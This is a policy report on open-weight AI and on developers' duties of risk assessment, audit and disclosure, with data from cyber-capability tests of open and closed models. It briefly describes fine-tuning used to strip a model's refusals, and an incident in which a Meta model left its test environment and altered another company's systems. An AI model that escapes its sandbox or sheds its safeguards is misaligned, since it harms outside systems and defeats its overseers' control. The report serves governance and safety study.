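# Open-source AI and the duties to assess risk and disclose it

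## What open-source AI is and which duties are in dispute

Open-source AI is AI that its developers release for anyone to use, study, modify and share, along with enough of the underlying material to make this practical. Many people also use the term loosely for any model they can download and run on their own machines. Governments are now placing duties on AI developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to audits and report what goes wrong. The people who drafted these duties mostly had in mind a company that keeps its model on its own servers and decides who may use it. A developer who publishes a model gives up that control, and legislators, companies and volunteer programmers disagree about which duties still make sense.

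### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input into output. Developers set the weights by training. The program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch it adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

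Anyone who has the weights benefits from that spending. They can run the model and train it further on a small set of their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in its house style, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Several arrangements fall between full secrecy and full release. The scale below follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, except for the last example, which comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

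| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API (a programming interface) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
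| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

Where "open source" begins on this scale depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its definition for AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they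 must describe where the data came from and how they were selected and processed. People still dispute this exception, and some reserve "fully open" for releases that include the data.

The Linux Foundation's AI branch grades releases instead of passing or failing them. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) sorts 17 components into three cumulative classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, evaluation results and basic documentation. A user can build a product on the model or fine-tune it.
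- Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, plus the evaluation data. A user can check the developer's benchmark claims.
- Class I, "Open Science Model", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from the middle of training. A user can audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model.

All three classes require open licences, so a model whose licence limits who may use it, or for what, does not qualify even for Class III. Several classes are more useful to a rule-writer than a single cutoff between open and closed, because different checks need different components. Testing whether a model can write malware requires only the weights, while checking whether the developer trained it on the test questions requires the training data.

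By either standard, most frontier models that the press calls open source are only open-weight. Their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and datasets. Some also release the weights under a restrictive licence, as Meta does with Llama. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, acknowledge that a developer may have legitimate reasons for these limits, such as protecting a competitive advantage or people's privacy.

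*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for documenting pretraining, the main phase of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 open-source ones met 16.07. Part of that gap arises because the availability of code and data affected the score and also determined which group a model was in. Within the open-weight group, 23 of the 27 stated the size of their training data, but none adequately broke the data down by subject domain and none released the training code. Documentation also did not reliably improve over time. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. A legislator who treats open weights as a form of disclosure is therefore crediting developers with documentation that many of them have not published.

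### The community around a model

Much of what makes a published model usable comes from people other than its developer. Programmers load it with shared libraries such as Transformers. Academics and volunteers assemble datasets, and groups such as the nonprofit EleutherAI maintain tools for running standard tests on models. Hosts store and distribute all of this. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted 2.96 million public models and more than a million datasets by the end of July 2026, according to a summary of the company's own report by the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

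Many of those models are modified versions of others. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can quantize it (store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or merge it with other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family relations across 1.86 million models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over several generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's base model; the rest were made from other people's versions.

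The biggest families are far larger. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) the number was above 300,000. Modified versions are also often downloaded. In the data behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads and models with further pretraining for another 16%, though some of these are developers' own refinements of their base models.

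Use is very uneven, however. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of all models account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters make up 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion about 1%. A duty that applied to every uploaded model would mostly cover models that hardly anyone uses.

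### The three duties

The duty of *risk assessment* requires a developer to find out what harm a model could do, and how likely that harm is, before deciding whether and how to release it. OpenAI did this voluntarily in August 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its staff fine-tuned the models as an adversary might and reported that the altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

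In an *audit*, an outsider checks the developer's work. For example, an independent firm might receive the model and the test records before release, rerun some of the tests, and state whether the results match the developer's claims.

A duty of *reporting or disclosure* requires the developer to tell an authority, its users or the public what it knows. The disclosure may be routine, such as a published summary of the training data, or it may follow an event, as when a developer learns that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network and notifies the regulator. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to reporting serious incidents of this kind to the EU AI Office.

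Legislators usually want the heaviest duties to fall on the most capable models, and many use training compute as the test. This is the amount of arithmetic that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. A standard estimate is

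training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. With 405 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. For models that use only part of their weights on each token, the formula counts only the active part. It also leaves out later stages of training in which the model learns from text it generates itself.

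Outsiders often have to calculate training compute themselves. Only two of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit fully documented their final training compute, but 37 gave the size of their data, and anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. Compute has a weakness as a test, because a small training run can be enough to strip out a model's safeguards. By the same formula, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which can be enough to do this, takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original training.

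### What publication changes

Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. Hosts can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

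The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and trace an attack to a customer. The publisher of a downloadable model can do none of this for copies that run on other people's machines, and may learn of an incident from news reports.

Users can also remove safeguards, either by deleting a filter that runs alongside the model or by fine-tuning away the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training unintentionally. Tse and colleagues point out that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits the danger mostly to well-resourced groups. However, one such group can publish its altered version for everyone else.

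When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, including those whose modified versions have the same flaw.

Finally, an open-source project may have no revenue and no single responsible body. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which open models account for 20% of usage but 4% of revenue. Well-funded companies such as Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI also publish weights, but a volunteer project may have no staff to receive or answer a legal notice. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives an example from ordinary software. A 2025 California law required operating system providers to collect each user's age at account setup, but some community-built versions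 of Linux have no central accounts. Legislators later revised the text to exclude systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them.

Closed models have milder forms of some of these problems. Attackers still get past their safeguards at a high rate, and a thief who stole the weights would have the same access as someone who downloads an open model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

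### What openness gives in return

The first benefit is outside scrutiny. Researchers, regulators and customers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. They may still miss important flaws, and the weights alone do not reveal what went into the training.

Releasing a model's weights helps research more directly. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which an API does not supply. Scientists who cannot afford to train a large model can also study and build on models that others have trained.

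Openness also gives users local control. A clinic can keep patient records on its own premises, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Slater notes that the developer of open-source software generally cannot withdraw permission from people who have built on it. Where weights come with similar terms, much of their appeal to these users is the same irreversibility that worries regulators.

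The remaining benefit is competition. Firms can build on a published model without paying a frontier company for every request, so they depend less on a few suppliers. This is the main theme of the July 2026 letter, and many of its signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. The argument may still be right, but Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to infer their value from research on open science and open-source software.

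### From the 2023 debates to the 2026 bills

The dispute took shape in 2023, when Meta's Llama gave outside programmers powerful models to build on and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) collects other statements from the period, including David Evan Harris's 2024 claim that open-source AI is "uniquely dangerous". President Biden imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced models by executive order in 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched one of OpenAI's best on several benchmarks, and the American debate turned towards competition with China. OpenAI published open weights that August. By July 2026, Google and OpenAI had joined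 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing the open-weight letter, but Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By late 2026, federal AI safety bills were before the US Congress.

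## Whether open release should change a developer's duties

The US government currently asks less of developers of open models than of developers of closed ones. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models, in which a developer might give officials access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. EconoTimes reported in *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. MacCarthy writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the resulting programme apparently leaves out open-weight models.

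People disagree about whether open release should change a developer's duties. Some want lighter duties for open developers generally, while others want the same duties for any model of a given capability. Others want a stricter limit for open releases, or want duties assigned by what each person along the chain from developer to user can know and control.

### Lighter duties

The broadest support for lenient treatment of open models is in the letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft hosts. It followed the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3's performance approached that of the leading American models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, most of them companies, but also EleutherAI, Mozilla and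 the Linux Foundation.

The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that closing models would not remove them. Outsiders can breach a closed model, and it can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. Relying on a few closed providers would also create single points of failure. The signatories therefore want legislators to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

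The letter takes no position on audits, mandatory risk assessment or incident reports. A company could sign it and support all three, so a legislator who cites it against an audit duty overstates what it says.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association of enterprise software companies, accepts narrow duties for frontier models rather than seeking a general exemption. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the alliance (2026) asked for targeted transparency requirements, "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that pose national security risks, and one national standard in place of differing state laws. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), wants governments to pay for shared evaluation frameworks and testing tools, and to protect customers' ability to choose between open and proprietary models. The group renewed its appeal in December, citing lower AI costs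 across industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Volunteer projects have a different complaint, about their capacity to comply. According to Slater, the Open Source Initiative and others who objected to California's age-check law worried that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state.

The most developed argument for lighter duties is a guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It argues that a rule worded the same for everyone can still burden open developers more. A company that keeps custody of its model can comply with export controls, licensing and vague liability rules, but a developer who has given up custody often cannot. Exempting cheap models does not solve this, because it leaves a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, beyond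 which an open developer faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. The commentary proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

Yet the same commentary accepts that frontier developers could be required to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing. It finds "few compelling public-interest objections" to this. It argues for lighter liability and restrictions, but largely keeps the duty to find out what a model can do.

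That seems the right place to stop, because the benefits of openness are a reason to allow releases but only a weak reason to skip testing them. They count against a test when its cost or delay would stop a worthwhile release. Waiting for demonstrated harm also suits open weights badly, because by then people will have copies that nobody can recall. Wide access helps defenders only where they can act as fast as attackers. In his reply to the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while building the defence takes years. The law and computing scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma had raised wider doubts earlier, arguing in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open weights are no panacea for innovation or accountability.

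### The same duties at the same capability

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. The letter, available from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was signed by groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories want audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and they want states to remain free to add their own rules. They cite incidents with AI agents that summer, several whistleblowers' accounts, and a record of voluntary promises whose scope the companies decide themselves.

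The signatories never mention open-weight or open-source models, so they have not, as a coalition, demanded equal treatment for open models. Their requests concern "advanced AI", which on a plain reading would include an open model that was advanced enough, but several of their complaints are about what companies do internally, such as keeping incidents with unreleased models secret. One signatory, the research group FAR.AI, co-hosted a workshop on governing open-weight models in Shanghai in 2026, which shows interest in the subject but no particular view of the duties.

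In a statement of 27 July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. This position is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand whether openness is dangerous. If an open model poses more risk, or if some new technique makes it safer, the tests should show it.

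MacCarthy offers the best example for treating open and closed models equally. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the older one's tests just because Meta made a separate business decision about the weights. The argument is hard to fault for accidents of this kind, because an agent that leaves its test environment does the same damage whoever holds the weights.

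Misuse is a harder case. Critics say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a closed provider can monitor customers who fine-tune its models and cut them off. A better answer is that many people run a model unmodified, and working safeguards still protect them and those around them. Another is that evaluators can also test the model with its safeguards removed, and the critics' objection is a reason to do so.

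Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives. The company has released no open-weight models, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its proposals closely, just as the chipmakers' interest is a reason to check the July letter, but it is not evidence about whether testing works.

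A more serious difficulty is deciding what "the same duties" would mean for open models. Pre-release tests and audits carry over with some changes, but duties to monitor users, suspend accounts or withdraw a faulty version do not. A law that imposed those duties unchanged would in effect ban open release. Even for the tests, a legislator has to choose whether open and closed models should face the same limit on capability or the same limit on expected harm. These limits differ if publication makes misuse easier, because an open model would then have a higher expected harm than a closed model with the same capability.

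### A lower threshold because nobody can undo the release

Tse and colleagues choose the limit on harm. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models and so is proposing limits for itself. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers, but a legislator could use the same reasoning.

A closed provider can assess its model as customers will use it, with refusals, monitoring and account controls in place. These safeguards reduce the danger, so the provider can accept a more capable model. Publishing the weights removes most of them. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the provider's controls stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. If the provider published the weights and the remaining safeguards stopped only 20%, 800 would succeed. To keep total harm the same, each success would have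 to do a sixteenth of the damage, so the published model would have to be less capable.

Tse and colleagues then ask who can exploit the weights. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks, from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. A single release reaches all of them, and ordinary users can run whatever altered versions the stronger groups publish. The developer therefore has to judge a model by the most a well-resourced adversary could make it do.

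When the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the framework advises staged release, access for vetted researchers or controlled download rather than a ban. Z.AI, for example, gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first, then widened access, and finally published the weights. For models well below the frontier, the framework advises simplified evaluation and self-governance. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control (an AI system acting beyond anyone's ability to stop it) out of their list of added risks, since they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Özcan and colleagues, writing about policy, similarly propose release tiers that allow developers more openness as they demonstrate safety.

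Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, but only under certain conditions, and a small calculation shows which. Suppose a release would bring a benefit *B*. With probability *p* the model is dangerous and also causes harm *H*. Waiting costs some of the benefit, *d*, but reveals whether the model is dangerous, so the developer can then publish only a safe one. Releasing now is worth *B* − *pH* on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *d*). Waiting is better when

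*p*(*H* − *B*) > (1 − *p*)*d*.

If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, delaying its open release is justified only if the net harm would be more than 99 times the loss from the delay. A pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but a rise in spam probably would not. A closed provider has less reason to wait, because it can launch the model, discover the problem and switch it off.

The calculation also assumes that the developer learns something by waiting and that the harm depends on this release. If the available tests cannot detect the danger, delay causes the loss *d* and brings no benefit. When an equally capable model is already available for download, or will be next month, withholding this one prevents very little harm. Tse and colleagues accept this and would scale the precautions to how a model compares with what already exists.

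Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also replies that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so if closed models are under control and open ones turn out to be dangerous, society gets six months' warning. That may be enough time to patch software that a new model can break into, provided the companies with the closed models disclose what they have found. It is not enough time to prepare defences against a new virus, which is Amodei's concern.

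This position is hard to write into law. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that includes how well a society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in one year or country and not in another. That is sensible advice for a company's safety team, but a developer facing a fine would want to know the limit in advance, so the law would need a simpler measure in place of that judgment.

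### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and rejects both a general exemption for open projects and a general duty on developers to police what others do with their work. California's legislators moved in that direction when they revised the age-check law to leave the duty with companies that have user accounts.

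Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party involved in AI should be responsible for what it controls. Model creators would be responsible for testing and the decision to release. Distributors would be responsible for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Product builders would be responsible for what the system may access and which actions need a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal already works roughly like this. The project is not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but its security team controls how it handles a reported vulnerability and keeps the report private until a fix is ready.

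This position rests on the argument that safety depends on how a model's output is used. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is the page it links to. The model never sees that page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same holds for much of biology, where most questions a weapon-maker would ask are ordinary laboratory questions. They therefore argue that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, such as in email filters. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for a few kinds of content that are harmful in any context, including sexual images of children. They would also require anyone who runs an open or closed model for others to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

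This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it does less to relieve the developer of other duties. Whether a model with certain tools and a given budget can carry out a long cyberattack for a user who wants one is a fact about the model, and the developer is well placed to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testing to give early warning of such abilities. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

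Another problem with the control principle is that developers choose how much control to keep. If duties simply shrank along with control, a company could shed them by publishing its weights. Assessing control separately before and after release avoids this. Before release, the developer decides what to train on, what to test and whether to release the model. Buytaert acknowledges that the release of a truly dangerous model might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. The principle therefore supports strict duties before release and light ones afterwards, when the developer can correct its documentation and pass on warnings but cannot supervise users it doesn't know.

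The "actual knowledge" standard needs a similar change, because developers who must act on what they know have a reason not to look for risks. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed this incentive in safety testing, where a company that builds a strong attack with its own model must then admit that it is releasing something dangerous. They therefore propose that third parties lead the tests. Legislators can address the same problem by holding developers responsible for what they would have learned from reasonable testing.

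In some cases, authorities will still be unable to find the people who had control of a model, such as when an anonymous modifier removes its safeguards and a stranger runs it at home. For such cases, Buytaert would let a government block a release, but only with clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

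### The facts in dispute

These camps disagree less about frontier models than their slogans suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary, Amodei, Tse and colleagues, and Buytaert all accept some form of testing before the release of a highly capable open model. How strict the testing should be and whether a bad result should stop the release are largely empirical questions.

*How much risk does release add?* The AI Frontiers commentary argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had made catastrophe much easier, though he expected that to change. The models have improved, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind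 the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A gap this short means that open models are close to the frontier, but also that withholding one may not keep the capability scarce for long. The case for a stricter threshold is weak if release adds little risk, but if it adds a lot for even one kind of catastrophe, lighter duties are hard to defend for the models that carry that risk.

*Can small projects bear the duties?* Amodei would exempt less capable models, and Tse and colleagues cover only frontier models, which most volunteers could not afford to train anyway. But a volunteer who fine-tunes a covered model might inherit its developer's obligations, and a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller projects as computing gets cheaper. Buytaert also warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would shield them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. Whether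 this happens depends on how much an audit costs and which developers have to pay for one.

*Do the duties reach developers abroad?* Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy is more confident about national law, because American law can reach both the hosts that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that rent out servers to run large models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The government could also make testing a condition of entry to the US market. But Alibaba put Qwen3.8-27B on the Chinese host ModelScope as well as on Hugging Face, and a model of that size does not need a rented data centre. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight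 Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban. If the law cannot reach foreign developers, a testing duty will fall mainly on domestic ones such as Meta and Reflection AI, and their customers will be able to download untested foreign models instead.

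## How to measure the risk that an open release adds

How much danger an open release adds depends on what people could already do without it. A language model that accurately describes a dangerous virus looks alarming if evaluators test it alone, but less so if a search engine finds the same description. Marginal risk is the difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

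*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for applying this idea, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. An assessor applies the method to one kind of misuse at a time.

### The six steps, applied to cyberattack

Kapoor and colleagues worked through an example from cybersecurity. Their answers date from February 2024.

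1. *Threat.* The assessor names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since finding weaknesses in software and writing malware need separate analyses. Kapoor and colleagues chose the automated search for weaknesses, by anyone from a lone hacker to a state.
2. *Existing risk.* The assessor works out how much of this happens without open models. Attackers have used automated search tools for years. They also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one weakness while defenders have to deal with all of them.
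3. *Existing defences.* Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
4. *Added risk.* The assessor looks for evidence that open models make things worse. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with one. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here. A provider can watch its customers, but a request to find weaknesses may well come from a defender.
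5. *Ease of new defences.* Defenders can respond to a new risk, in this case by using language models to test their own software. They also have better access than attackers to the systems they protect.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The assessor states what the conclusion depends on. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that improved models would not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence.

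They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no expertise produce such images, victims had already come forward, and many of the models could run on a phone.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of open models, each on a different misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of the six is enough by itself to show that open models increased the risk, though the gaps do not make the studies wrong. A regulator could use the same steps as a checklist for the assessments that developers submit.

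The method does not settle whether to release a model. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the benefits of release and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also starts from a malicious user, so it misses harm that a model causes by accident.

The 2024 conclusion on cyberattacks depends largely on the assumption that defenders will have better tools. Defenders can use the best closed models, so this assumption is more likely to hold when open models are well behind. Government testers have since measured how far behind open models are.

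### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its staff tested an open model, found the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between the two release dates.

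The evaluation used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, rated by how much security experience a person would need to do them, from almost none to more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step path that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This gave AISI its estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it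 had only a few networks to test on.

The lag does not account for price, which matters to an attacker. A full-length run on a network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the networks, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

That same month, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were released. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it well ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known weakness in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind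 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most severe kind of result, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

After that assessment, Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new networks with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the networks. The machines in "Doing Life" run antivirus software. In "Doing Life Advanced",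 the model starts outside the network without a password. "Zero Energy" has no deliberate way in, and its reviewers did not know of any other.

| Test | Open model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (July) | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps (July) | Kimi K3: completed 1 of 10 runs; reached step 17 on average | Leading US models: reached step 28.5 on average; the best two completed 6 and 7 of 10 runs |
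| Doing Life, 23 steps (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: completed 3 of 10 runs; reached step 20 on average | Claude Mythos 5: completed 2 of 10 runs; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced, 23 steps (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: completed 1 of 10 runs | Claude Mythos 5: completed none; best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: completed none of 12 runs | Claude Mythos 5: completed none of 12 runs |

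Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs on Doing Life and the other model in two of ten, which is too few runs to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from about 3% to 56% for the other model. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, testers would need nearly 300 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

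Ten runs per model can still reveal a large gap. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded once and the best closed model seven times. If two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A rule that relies on such tests should therefore require developers to report the number of runs, and should not base any decision on a difference of one success.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and notes that AISI gave no such figure for Mythos 5. Attackers also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, then at three successes in ten runs, each success on Doing Life would cost about $140, which is still very little for breaking into a company's network.

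### What a lag gives defenders

AISI, like Astral Codex Ten, treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, but defenders can use only part of it. Suppose a closed model gains an ability in January and an open model matches it in June. If the developer and government testers take six weeks to recognise the ability and warn others, defenders have three and a half months left. A software company might fix its product in that time, but a hospital that updates its systems twice a year might not update before June.

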